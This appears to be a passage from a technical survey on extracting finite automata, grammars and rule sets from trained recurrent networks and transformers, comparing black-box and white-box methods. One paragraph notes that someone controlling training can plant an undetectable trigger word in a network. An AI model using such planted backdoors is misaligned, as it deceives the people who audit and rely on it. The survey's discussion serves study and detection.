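Their machines produce an output for every symbol, while a Boolean acceptor gives only one bit per word, so telling its states apart may require longer continuations. The evidence on trained networks suggests that errors are more numerous than a lock's single exception and often easier to find.

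Omlin and Giles found early on that their networks misclassified a much larger share of long words than of short ones. Networks can also make errors on rare words much more often than ordinary tests show. The chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained on the most games rarely made an illegal move in ordinary tests, but often did against an opponent who tried to provoke one. Weiss and colleagues found misclassified words even in networks with perfect training and test accuracy.

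Weiss and colleagues also report that for some networks their procedure can run for a long time and produce a DFA with more than 30,000 states. They stopped it early in these cases, and the resulting DFAs still agreed well with the networks. L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so, unlike a lock, a network that imitates a simple language but takes tens of thousands of states to model has irregularities almost everywhere.

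Queries can also miss common errors if the analyst looks in the wrong place. *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (Arefin, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studies parsers, which accept or reject source code, rather than neural networks, but the problem is the same. Two earlier tools for inferring grammars check each proposed generalisation on at most 50 sample programs. If 1 per cent of the programs a generalisation allows are invalid, 50 independent samples will include no invalid program about 60 per cent of the time.

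A third tool, Crucio, had reported high scores on large programming languages. Its developers had measured precision, the share of programs built from the inferred grammar that the parser accepts, by replacing one piece of a valid program and leaving the rest unchanged. Arefin and colleagues compared this with generating whole programs from the grammar:

| Language | precision, one piece replaced | precision, whole programs |
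|---|---|---|
| C | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Java | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Nearly every complete C program that the grammar generated was invalid. The tests missed this because they stayed close to words already known to be valid, not because of a lock.

None of this shows how often trained networks have a lone exception like the one in the (ab)* example. Random testing can't measure that, because networks with and without such an exception almost always pass the same tests. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce many of these exceptions. A network could plausibly acquire one by memorising a mislabelled training word, and an analyst who has the training data can guard against that by querying every word in it.

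The objection is weakest when someone plants the exception on purpose. Angluin describes her 1981 argument as one based on passwords, which people set deliberately. Similarly, a person who controls the training can choose a trigger word that no one else would think to try. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that such planted behaviour can be impossible for any efficient analyst to detect through queries.

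## Choosing a formal model when the architecture is unknown

Before extraction, an analyst has to choose a hypothesis class, the kind of formal model to look for, such as DFAs or grammars for nested brackets. L* always stops if the network's language is regular, but it may never stop if it isn't, as with Dyck-1. A black-box analyst has no way to know whether the language is regular.

### What recurrent networks and transformers can recognise

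Even if the architecture were known, the choice of formal model would also depend on the network's arithmetic. Some theorists have proved that recurrent networks can run any program, and others that they can do no more than finite automata. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, explain that both results are correct under different assumptions about arithmetic. Running any program requires unlimited precision, as in the undecidability proofs above, whereas a fixed number of bits per value makes every recurrent network a finite automaton.

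A DFA can be a poor model of a real network, even though the network has fixed precision. Suppose a recurrent network tracks the nesting depth of brackets in a 32-bit integer. It handles Dyck-1 correctly up to a depth of about four billion, and its minimal DFA needs at least that many states. A grammar with two rules describes the same behaviour at every depth that anyone would test. So the useful criterion for choosing a class is whether it contains a model that is both small and accurate.

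Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise every regular language, while fixed-precision transformers recognise only some of them. Which ones depends on small design details. The transformers they study have no position vectors, and each position attends only to its best match, taking the nearest or the farthest if several tie. These transformers can recognise (ab)* but not (aa)*, the set of words made up of an even number of a's.

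Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over positions. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) shows that a fixed-precision transformer with this kind of attention and no position vectors recognises exactly the languages definable in a small logic. Formulas in this logic can state that a symbol occurs somewhere earlier, but not that it comes immediately before. Such a transformer therefore cannot recognise even (ab)*.

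According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), theorists commonly assume instead that precision grows with the logarithm of the word's length, which is enough to store a count of the symbols read so far. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites proofs that transformers with this precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by shallow circuits whose gates can take majority votes. TC⁰ contains Dyck-1, but according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), it is unknown whether TC⁰ contains every regular language.

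The number format matters too. Nowak and colleagues found that diagonal state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks, can track whether they have read an even or odd number of symbols when they use unsigned integers, but not when they use floating-point numbers. Converting a trained network to a more compact number format could therefore change which languages it can recognise.

Even when a transformer's language is regular, its DFA may be far too large to extract. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers that count up to 2^(2^N) but whose size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 6, the count reaches 2^64, about 18 quintillion. The smallest DFAs for such languages are doubly exponential in the size of the transformer, and the shortest accepted word can be doubly exponentially long. An analyst who queried such a transformer would see only rejections, and L* would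 return the one-state DFA that rejects everything. With the weights, an algorithm can decide whether a transformer of this kind accepts any word, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the algorithm may need exponential memory.

### Bounded-L*

Mayr and Yovine look for a DFA anyway, but limit the search. Their algorithm, Bounded-L*, runs L* until a DFA passes the PAC test or the run reaches a maximum number of states or a maximum query length, both set by the analyst. If the run reaches a limit, the algorithm returns its latest DFA, which has failed the test and so has no ordinary PAC guarantee.

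The failed test still limits how wrong the DFA can be. Suppose the DFA disagrees with the network on a fraction p of words. The probability of seeing exactly k disagreements among r random words is

C(r, k) p^k (1 − p)^(r−k),

where C(r, k) again counts the ways to choose the k words. Since p^k is at most 1 and 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this probability is at most C(r, k) e^(−p(r−k)). Mayr sets this expression equal to δ and solves for p:

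ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k).

If the true disagreement rate were above ε*, the probability of seeing exactly k disagreements would be below δ. With δ = 0.05 and 74 test words, ε* is 10 per cent for one disagreement and 28 per cent for five.

These figures are higher than they need to be because the derivation drops the factor p^k. An exact binomial calculation gives about 6 and 14 per cent. The formula also has a smaller error that makes the figures slightly too low, because it treats the last test as if it were the only one. The later bound by Mayr, Yovine and Visca adds i ln 2 to the numerator for the i-th test, so it gives slightly higher figures for the same two cases.

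Mayr tried Bounded-L* on a deliberately difficult case, an LSTM that had learned its source language badly. He trained it on 160,000 words of up to ten symbols, labelled by a known DFA, and it still misclassified 42.96 per cent of 16,000 test words. He ran the extraction 20 times with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of ten states. Every run hit the limit, and the runs produced six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states. These exceed the limit because the algorithm counts states only after building a DFA.

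All six DFAs disagreed with the LSTM on less than 5 per cent of random test words. They were good models of a bad network . But the analyst gets a different model depending on which random words the test happens to draw. Mayr's other experiments show how much this varies:

| Source language | network's error | limit | different DFAs | states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the empty word and all words ending in a | 0% | not reached | 1 | 2 |
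| a small regular language | 43% | 10 states | 6 | 11–13 |
| the same language, new training data | 33% | queries of 12 symbols | 11 | 4–27 |
| a protocol for resending lost messages | 25% | queries of 5 symbols | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| valid sessions on a shopping website | 0.006% | 10 states, queries of 16 symbols | 6 | 3–13 |

The first network was perfect on every test set, and all 100 runs recovered the source DFA. The last network was nearly perfect but still yielded six different DFAs, so poor training is not the only cause of the variation. Mayr suggests that the network's language may not be regular, and that the random sampling and the choice of counterexample add to the variation. He reports that a follow-up study found no better way to choose the counterexample than taking the shortest.

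The variation can be useful because two DFAs can be compared exactly, without sampling. An analyst can run the extraction twice and look for a word on which the resulting DFAs differ. One of them must be wrong about that word, and a single query to the network shows which. Reaching a limit, however, is little evidence of whether the hypothesis class fits. A run limited to ten states ends the same way whether the network's language needs 20 states or isn't regular.

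### Learning grammars for nested brackets

If the analyst suspects nesting, a larger class, such as the visibly pushdown languages, may fit better. In these languages, each symbol has a fixed role as an opening bracket, a closing bracket, or neither. A visibly pushdown grammar describes such a language with a finite list of rules. Dyck-1 belongs to this class and needs only two rules: a balanced word is either empty or has the form a S b S, where each S stands for any balanced word.

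Da Silva and Yovine learn these grammars from any acceptor that returns one bit. Their starting point is VPL*, a method that Benoît Barbot and colleagues published in 2021. VPL* turns each balanced word into a tree, so that a finite machine can handle nesting of any depth. The empty word becomes a leaf, written □. An opening symbol becomes a node with two children: on the left, the tree for whatever stands inside the brackets, and on the right, the matching closing symbol. A closing symbol has one child, which is the tree for whatever comes next. So ab becomes a(□, b(□)), and aabb becomes

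a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

Reading the symbols from the outside in and from left to right gives back aabb.

A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state based on the states of its children. For Dyck-1 it needs two states, "balanced" and "closing":

- A leaf □ is balanced.
- A node b is closing if its child is balanced.
- A node a is balanced if its left child is balanced and its right child is closing.

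The automaton accepts if the root is balanced and rejects any tree that fits none of these rules. In the tree for aabb, the inner a is balanced and the outer b is closing, so the root is balanced. The automaton does not need to count the depth, because the tree's structure already pairs the matching brackets.

An extension of L* learns tree automata much as L* learns DFAs, using trees instead of words. VPL* then converts the automaton into a grammar. The original method searched for counterexamples in the hidden states of a recurrent network, which requires white-box access. Da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with the PAC test on random trees, so the method also works on transformers.

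### How the old method hides bad news

The learner builds its own trees, and many of them do not follow the encoding. VPL* answers "reject" for all such trees without running the network. This is harmless if the network really does reject every unbalanced word, but otherwise the learner never finds out. Da Silva and Yovine's new policy sends some of these trees to the network:

| Tree | word | old answer | new answer |
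|---|---|---|---|
| a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | aabb, correctly encoded | the network's | the network's |
| a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | aabb, wrongly encoded | reject | reject |
| a(a(□, b(□)), □) | aab, unbalanced | reject | the network's |

The new policy still rejects the wrongly encoded tree for aabb because the correct tree already records the network's answer. Recording it twice would force the learner to add states that reflect only the encoding.

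The PAC test cannot correct the old policy's errors, because it compares the tree automaton with the policy's answers, and the policy rejects unbalanced words regardless of the network's output. The automaton can therefore pass with high confidence even if the network accepts a large share of unbalanced words.

As an artificial example, Da Silva and Yovine built an acceptor that accepts every word over an opening bracket, a closing bracket and one neutral symbol. A one-state DFA describes it perfectly, and L* would find that DFA at once. The old policy instead produced a grammar for balanced words, which wrongly rejects every unbalanced word. They also added a side check that sends the unbalanced words to the acceptor and records the answers without showing them to the learner. The acceptor accepted all 684 of these words.

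The same thing happened with a real network, a transformer that Matías Molinolo had trained to recognise Dyck-1:

| | old policy | new policy |
|---|---|---|
| membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| queries on unbalanced words | 78 | 12,001 |
| unbalanced words accepted | 33 | 9,535 |
| states in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| extracted grammar | Dyck-1 | Dyck-1 |

This transformer accepted thousands of queries with too many opening or closing brackets, but without the side check, the old method would have reported that the transformer had learned Dyck-1 perfectly. Several trees can stand for the same word, so the table counts queries, not distinct words. The learner did not draw the queries at random, so 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an error rate. But even one such acceptance rules out a visibly pushdown language with these brackets.

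The last row matters most to users of such a tool. The new policy also ended with the Dyck-1 grammar, because the conversion from tree automaton to grammar keeps only the part that deals with balanced words. The 53-state automaton and the list of accepted unbalanced words show what the grammar leaves out, so an analyst who reads only the grammar would be misled under either policy.

The choice of hypothesis class can therefore keep the analyst from seeing evidence against it. A method that queries only the words its class allows can return a small but wrong model. DFAs are safer because L* can query every word over the alphabet, and a poor fit shows up as a DFA that keeps growing. The simplest protection is a final test on random words drawn from the whole alphabet. The analyst counts every unbalanced word as one that the grammar rejects and compares the result with the network. If the transformer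 wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unbalanced words, a random sample of 74 of them misses the problem about once in 2,500 attempts.

On 15 artificial targets that were visibly pushdown languages, and so fit the chosen class, both policies made the same number of queries and found the same grammars. None of the 24,228 queries on unbalanced words led to an acceptance. Another artificial target accepted balanced words and also balanced words with a single closing bracket in front. All 1,777 unbalanced acceptances under the new policy had too many closing brackets and none had too many opening ones, so the extra answers pointed directly to the flaw.

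To extract a visibly pushdown model, analysts have to state in advance which symbols open and close brackets, unless they use V-Star, a 2024 method by Xiaodong Jia and Gang Tan that infers this from sample inputs. Visibly pushdown languages also have no unique smallest automaton, so the size of an extracted model is a less reliable guide to the complexity of the network's behaviour than the size of a minimal DFA. Da Silva and Yovine found that most of the 259 grammar rules extracted from the transformer were unreachable or duplicated.

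### Horn rules for fixed-length inputs

When a network reads a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, it always has a finite model, since a table can list its output for every possible input. The analyst's problem is to find a model small enough to read. One candidate is a set of Horn rules, which have the form "if all of these are true, then that is true". For example, "if horse and wings, then pegasus" is a Horn rule, but "if pet, then cat or dog" is not, because its conclusion has two alternatives.

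Three queries can prove that no set of Horn rules matches a network. If two inputs satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the input in which a variable is true exactly when it is true in both. If a network accepts "cat only" and "dog only" but rejects an input with neither, it has learned something like "cat or dog", which Horn rules cannot express.

In 1992, Angluin and colleagues gave an algorithm for learning Horn rules from membership and equivalence queries. The algorithm may never stop on a network that does not follow Horn rules. In the example, the rejected empty input makes the algorithm add the rules "cat is always true" and "dog is always true". The accepted input "dog only" refutes the first rule, and "cat only" refutes the second. The algorithm is then back where it started, with the empty input as a counterexample again.

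Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, fix this by storing the accepted inputs. When these show that any Horn rule excluding a certain rejected input would also exclude an accepted one, the algorithm records the rejected input as an exception. It always stops, and it returns the tightest set of Horn rules that every accepted input satisfies, called the Horn envelope. It makes at most on the order of v(h + x) equivalence queries, where v is the number of variables, h the number of rules in the envelope and x the number of exceptions.

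"Cat or dog" has one exception, but a network with 20 inputs that accepts whenever an even number of them are true has 524,268, and its envelope gives almost no information about it. An analyst should therefore look at the exceptions as well as the rules, since a long list of exceptions shows that Horn rules are the wrong class.

Blum and colleagues applied the algorithm to language models based on BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads whole sentences. The variables described gender, occupation, time period and location. A wrapper turned each combination into a sentence and the model's response into a yes or no. The extracted rules linked certain occupations to one gender, in line with earlier findings of bias in these models. The method is fully black-box, since it runs the model to answer membership queries and uses random samples in place of equivalence queries. It still depends on the wrapper,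 and Blum and colleagues cite evidence that changing only the tense of such test sentences changes the associations researchers find.

Persia and Ozaki (2022) used a similar black-box method in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, but their network also accepted "unknown" as an input value. They started with the records of 165 liver cancer patients, split numerical values into low, middle and high, and added the negation of each variable as another variable, for a total of 204. They then turned the records into rules, labelled random inputs with those rules, and trained the network on the labelled inputs.

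After 100 equivalence queries and about 60 hours, the extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8 per cent of test inputs, and the network disagreed with the source rules on 6.0 per cent. The extracted rules matched the network fairly well, but the experiment favoured the method because nearly all the source rules fitted the Horn format by design. The extracted rules were also hard to read, with about 40 conditions each. The experiment does not show how well Horn rules would describe a network trained directly on the patients' outcomes.

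### Decision diagrams and binarised networks

Another compact model for fixed-length inputs is the ordered binary decision diagram. It is a flow chart that checks the variables one at a time in a fixed order and ends in accept or reject. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a single neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 when

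1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron needs A or B if C is 0, and both if C is 1. A diagram for this function can check C first, then A, and then B only if C and A don't determine the output. It has four decision points, while a full table has eight rows. For a fixed order of variables, the smallest diagram is unique, as the minimal DFA is for a regular language. An analyst can quickly count the accepted inputs from the diagram.

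In 2019 Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi learned such diagrams from binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Their Angluin-style algorithm answers membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries it uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a logical formula. The solver gives an exact answer for the chosen region of inputs, but building the formula requires the network's weights, so only the membership queries are black-box. Replacing the solver with random tests would make the method fully black-box, but would weaken the exact answer to a PAC guarantee.

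Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe this approach in *BDD4BNN* as limited to toy networks. On one with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, the learner took 403 seconds to cover every input that differed from a given image in at most six places. Their white-box method, which builds the diagram directly from the weights, took about three seconds on a slightly larger network.

That region contains about 83 million inputs. For a network this small, an analyst with only black-box access could query all of them and get an exact result without a learning algorithm. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. With 784 variables, the size of a standard image of a handwritten digit, about 16 billion inputs are within four changes of a given image.

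Having access to the weights does not guarantee a small diagram either. When Zhang and colleagues tried to cover all possible inputs instead of a region around one image, a network with 36 inputs required three hours and about 153 million diagram nodes. With 64 inputs, the computation did not finish within their eight-hour limit.

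## What access to the hidden states adds

An analyst who sees only a network's answers can prove that two words belong to different Nerode classes, but never that they belong to the same one. With access to a recurrent network's hidden states, the analyst can sometimes prove that two words are equivalent, because words that lead to the same state always are. Exact matches are rare, so white-box methods assume that words leading to nearby states are usually equivalent too. The methods differ in what they count as nearby and in what they do when the assumption fails.

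### Clustering hidden states

Clustering groups the hidden states by how close they are to one another, instead of using a fixed grid as Omlin and Giles did. A common algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple extraction method of this kind. The method runs a set of words through the network, records every hidden state and sorts these into k clusters, which become the states of the DFA. To find the transitions, it starts the network from the centre of each cluster, feeds in each symbol and notes which cluster the result falls into.

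A cluster's centre is an average, so the network may never reach it by reading a word. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses, for comparison, a version that avoids this by taking a majority vote over the real hidden states in each cluster. Like the grid, neither version detects when a cluster contains words that the network treats differently.

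Weiss and colleagues tried both the grid and clustering on larger networks. Even with only two intervals per hidden number, the grid for their smallest networks had 2^50 cells. On networks that had learned ten-state languages, the grid method often produced more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds and still lacked the transitions needed to process almost all words of 1,000 symbols. Clustering, with up to 100 clusters, found roughly three levels of nesting in networks trained on brackets. For a network trained on email addresses, it returned a DFA that rejects every string.

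### Refining the partition only where it fails

The method of Weiss and colleagues uses hidden states to answer the equivalence queries of L\*. It compares the latest hypothesis from L\* with a second automaton, called the abstraction, which has one state for each region in a partition of the hidden-state space. To find the abstraction's transitions, the method takes the first hidden state that reached each region, applies the update function g for each symbol and notes which region the result falls in. If the two automata classify a word differently, a query to the network shows which one is wrong about it.

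The search reads words through both automata in parallel, shortest words first. Suppose the network has learned (ab)\* perfectly and L\* first proposes the two-state DFA that wrongly treats b like a. The partition starts with a single region containing everything.

1. The empty word λ and the word a both lead to the only region, but they lead the hypothesis to two different states. This is a conflict. The hypothesis is minimal, so some continuation must separate its two states, and here the empty continuation does. The network accepts λ and rejects a, as the hypothesis predicts, so the partition is at fault.
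2. The method splits the region so that the hidden states after λ and after a fall on different sides, and the search starts again.
3. Suppose the hidden states after b, aa, ba and bb now share a region of their own. The word b leads to that region while the hypothesis is in its rejecting state, and bb leads there while the hypothesis is in its accepting state. This is another conflict. The network rejects both words but the hypothesis accepts bb, so this time the hypothesis is at fault, and L\* receives bb as a counterexample.
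4. L\* proposes the three-state DFA. The next search finds no conflict, and the extraction ends.

If the search comes across a word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently, it returns that word at once.

Weiss and colleagues split a region by fitting a support-vector classifier. Its boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the hidden state that caused the conflict and the earlier ones in the region, and can curve around a point. Each split adds exactly one region, however many dimensions the hidden state has.

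Splitting so sparingly can end the search too early. If the hidden state after b had landed on the same side as the one after a in step 2, the search would not have continued from b. It would have found no conflict, and the method would have accepted the wrong two-state DFA. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer than the others, cutting the space along the ten hidden numbers that differ most between the conflicting states, which gives up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected word to check against every hypothesis. Even so, in one of their 54 experiments on random regular languages, the method accepted a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly.

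The method checks every counterexample against the network, so the extracted DFA never has more states than the network's outputs require. But finishing the search does not prove that the DFA and the network agree on words that were not searched, and the method gives no error bound comparable to the PAC guarantee.

### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis use no equivalence queries. They sample a few hundred short words and build a tree with one node for every prefix. Each node stores the network's answer and hidden state for its prefix. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but accepts nothing outside it.

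They then merge two nodes if the network gives the same answer on both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical, and use a threshold of 1 − κ for some small κ. A merge can create a loop. For example, if the node for ab merges with the node for the empty word, then reading ab leads back to the start, and the automaton accepts abab, ababab and so on, even if the sample contained none of them. Finally, they reduce the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

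A black-box analyst could build the same tree but would not know which nodes to merge. For (ab)\*, the network rejects both a and b, and only a continuation shows that they differ. The method compares hidden states instead of testing continuations, but the outcome depends on κ. With κ = 0.5, it merged so many nodes that the automaton accepted only the empty word. With κ = 0.01, it merged too few, but the final step removed the redundant states and left the correct DFA.

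From 300 words of length ten, the method recovered the right DFA for the first six Tomita languages in all five runs. On the seventh, it agreed with the network on 99.6 per cent of test words, against 57 per cent for k-means. These results are a little flattering, since every network had scored 100 per cent on words longer than those in its training data. They don't show how well the method works on a network that has learned its language badly.

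Merrill and Tsilivis trained one network for two passes through the data and another for 20. Both classified every word in the development set correctly, but the second needed far fewer sample words for a correct extraction. The answers alone would not have revealed this difference. Longer training seems to pull the hidden states of equivalent words together.

### Kolen's objection

John Kolen warned in "Fool's Gold" (1994) that an automaton extracted from hidden states may reflect the observer's partition of those states rather than the network. Muškardin attributes the problem to the information that any method loses when it divides a continuous space into finitely many pieces.

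For example, suppose a network tracks the nesting depth d of brackets in one hidden number, h = 1 − 2^(−d), so that depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. A second number records whether a bracket has closed too early. With exact arithmetic, the network recognises Dyck-1. If an analyst cuts the range of h into four equal intervals, the resulting DFA merges depths 2 and 3, so it accepts aaabb, which the network rejects. Eight intervals give a DFA that counts to three, and 1,024 intervals give one that counts to ten. The analyst might therefore report a maximum depth of two, three or ten, depending only on the number of intervals.

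The best reply to Kolen's objection is to use the partition only to suggest words to test. In the method of Weiss and colleagues, every state of the final DFA is based on the network's own outputs, so a bad partition cannot add states. It can still end the search too early, so this answers only part of the objection. When they extracted DFAs from networks trained on nested brackets, almost every counterexample led L\* to accept one more level of nesting. For an LSTM, the process reached depth eight before time ran out, so that depth reflects the time limit at least as much as the network.

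Merrill and Tsilivis offer another reply, for simple recurrent networks whose hidden numbers pass through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1. As training makes the weights larger, these numbers move towards the two extremes. If all of them were exactly −1 or 1, the network would be a finite automaton without an observer having to group its states. Two such hidden states of 100 numbers that differ in a single place have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would merge only identical states. In real networks, the hidden numbers are only approximately −1 or 1. The argument also does not cover LSTMs, which can use a hidden number as a counter.

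### Why finite precision does not help

Another possible reply to Kolen is that every recurrent network is a finite automaton at fixed precision. A network with 64 hidden numbers of 32 bits each stores 2,048 bits between symbols, so it has at most 2^2048 (about 3 × 10^616) hidden states, and its minimal DFA has at most that many states.

In principle, this bound guarantees that L\* stops, but it is too large to be useful in practice. It limits L\* to 2^2048 equivalence queries, and an analyst who used it as the limit m in the W-method would need test words of around 10^616 symbols, which are too long to write down. The bound is also the same for a network that has learned (ab)\* perfectly and one with random weights. Extraction depends on how many Nerode classes the network has, which cannot be inferred from the number of bits.

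The count does not carry over directly to transformers. A recurrent network stores 2,048 bits however long the word is, but a transformer stores vectors for every position, so its storage grows with the length of the word.

### Transformers have no running state

This growth also causes problems for the white-box methods. Clustering and the method of Weiss and colleagues both find a transition by starting from a stored hidden state and feeding in one more symbol. State merging just compares stored vectors, but it is justified only if words with the same vector always give the same output when followed by the same symbols, as they do in a recurrent network.

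Each position in a transformer can attend to all earlier positions, so the final vector need not record everything about the input that affects later outputs. Suppose a transformer for (ab)\* has a final vector that records only whether to accept. The vector is the same after a as after b, since the network rejects both words. After one more b, however, the network accepts ab and rejects bb. Treating the vector as a state would therefore merge the Nerode classes of a and b.

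Two studies from 2024 apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers anyway. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) use the vector just before the output layer as the state. To follow a transition, they run the transformer on the whole word with the next symbol added. They trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages, using sequences of 32 symbols, and measured accuracy on the last ten positions of 100-symbol sequences.

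For five of the languages, including (ab)\*, all three runs recovered the source automaton. But the transformers were trained to output the automaton's current state, not just accept or reject, which favours the method because their final vectors had to keep the states apart.

The two exceptions were the language of words that begin with 1, which one of the three transformers failed to learn well, and Parity, the language of words with an odd number of 1s. On Parity, the transformers were right on only 46 per cent of the late positions, and the extracted machines agreed with them on only 50 per cent. Yet two of the three runs returned the exact automaton for Parity, because the search starts with the shortest words, on which the transformers were correct, and stopped before reaching the lengths at which they failed. The extracted automaton therefore modelled the source language accurately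 but the network poorly, and the same confusion between the two affected Omlin and Giles's experiments.

Extraction revealed more when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on correct words. For three languages, including (ab)\*, the extracted machines had no failure state. The training data contained no words that broke the pattern, so the transformers had not learned that such a word stays incorrect whatever follows.

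Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, obtain a recurrent state by training a separate recurrent network to imitate both the transformer's decisions and its final internal vector. They then extract a DFA from this network. On languages that the transformer had learned perfectly, the DFA agreed with it on every test word. On four of the five languages it had not learned, agreement ranged from 69 to 76 per cent. On the fifth, Parity, the DFA agreed with the transformer on 99.6 per cent of words, although the recurrent network agreed with it on only 50 per cent. Most likely, the transformer gave almost every word the same answer, which a tiny DFA can copy.

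Adriaensen and Maene object that a DFA obtained this way follows the internal states of the imitation, and they consider the extra network redundant. The results support part of this objection. Mistakes in the imitation can pass into the DFA, and an analyst who compares only the DFA with the transformer can't tell which step introduced an error.

A more principled approach is to rewrite attention as a recurrence. Attention's output at each position is a weighted average, which a recurrent network can compute exactly by carrying a running average and the logarithm of the total weight so far. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) prove this for a one-layer transformer, then approximate the recurrent network with a weighted automaton, using a finite part of the Hankel matrix.

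The weights depend on the attending position, so the running totals for one position can't be reused for the next. With one layer and no position vectors, a network could keep separate totals for each possible last symbol, since the last symbol alone determines the weights. With more layers, the weights depend on all the preceding symbols, so a short list of totals is not enough.

### Comparisons with black-box methods

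Weiss and colleagues compared their white-box search with random sampling on networks that recognised balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Each method had 400 seconds. The table gives the extracted DFA's agreement with the network on its training words, and how many levels of nesting L\* had learned:

| Network | agreement, white-box | agreement, random | depth, white-box | depth, random |
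|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random sampling did badly because balanced words are rare. The shortest word with two levels of nesting is (()), which turns up about once in 615,000 random four-symbol words over this 28-symbol alphabet. The sampler tried at most 1,000 words of each length. The white-box search found (()) in 1.2 seconds. It later found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly.

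A network trained on simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. But the white-box method did not produce a good model either. Its last DFA had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words.

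Random sampling is a weak opponent, however. The model-guided tests described earlier also use no hidden states, and they choose words much more cleverly. Muškardin and three co-authors compared such tests with the white-box method and with PAC sampling in a 2022 paper, which became a chapter of his thesis. They trained recurrent networks on the seven Tomita languages until each scored 100 per cent in training and testing, and gave each method 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the final DFA:

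| Source language | white-box | PAC sampling | model-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| (ab)\* | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| no odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| no 000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| an even number of 0s and of 1s | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| numbers of 0s and 1s equal modulo 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L\* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so a larger DFA here means the method found more of the network's real behaviour. The network for (ab)\* had at least 44 Nerode classes, although it had passed every test and its source language has three. The white-box method stopped at the three-state DFA for the source language. For 0\*1\*0\*1\*, which needs five states, it stopped before reaching five.

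The white-box search has this weakness because it stops once the abstraction and the hypothesis match, even if time remains, and because it explores each region only from the first hidden state that reached it. A coarse partition can therefore hide errors that longer testing would find. The guided tests also become more efficient as they find errors. In a separate run on the third language in the table, they needed 1,428 words to refute the correct five-state DFA and at most 124 for each later hypothesis, because each error added structure for the next tests to follow. Random sampling needed 33,929 words to refute the same five-state DFA.

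That last number also shows that the five-state DFA was wrong about very few of the random words. A person can read a DFA of that size, but could hardly read one with 3,945 states. An analyst who wants a summary of the network may well prefer the small DFA, while one who is looking for errors needs the counterexamples that refute it. The comparison is limited because the researchers reported one representative run for each case and the networks were small.

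The 2023 TAYSIR competition was a broader test. Entrants received trained networks, including their weights and hidden states, and had to submit simpler models that imitated them. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. Muškardin and colleagues won without using the hidden states. Their black-box method combined L\* or the Kearns-Vazirani algorithm with model-guided tests.

In the track for networks that accept or reject words, Eyraud and colleagues measured each model's error as the share of test words on which it disagreed with the network. The baseline in the table is their own k-means method, which reads the hidden states:

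| Task | network | states in the winners' DFA | winners' error | baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple recurrent | 7,708 | 7.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | simple recurrent | 8 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | GRU | 9 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | GRU | 5 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | GRU | 5 | 0% | 52.1% |
| 6 | LSTM | 18 | 0.002% | 49.8% |
| 7 | transformer | 2 | 0% | not listed |
| 8 | GRU | no useful model | 32.7% | 32.7% |
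| 9 | simple recurrent | about 200 | 0.75% | 92.7% |
| 10 | GRU | about 1,500 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| 11 | LSTM | about 500 | 0.84% | 71.0% |

The winners' report gives similar figures as fractions but adds a percent sign, so its errors look about a hundred times smaller than they were.

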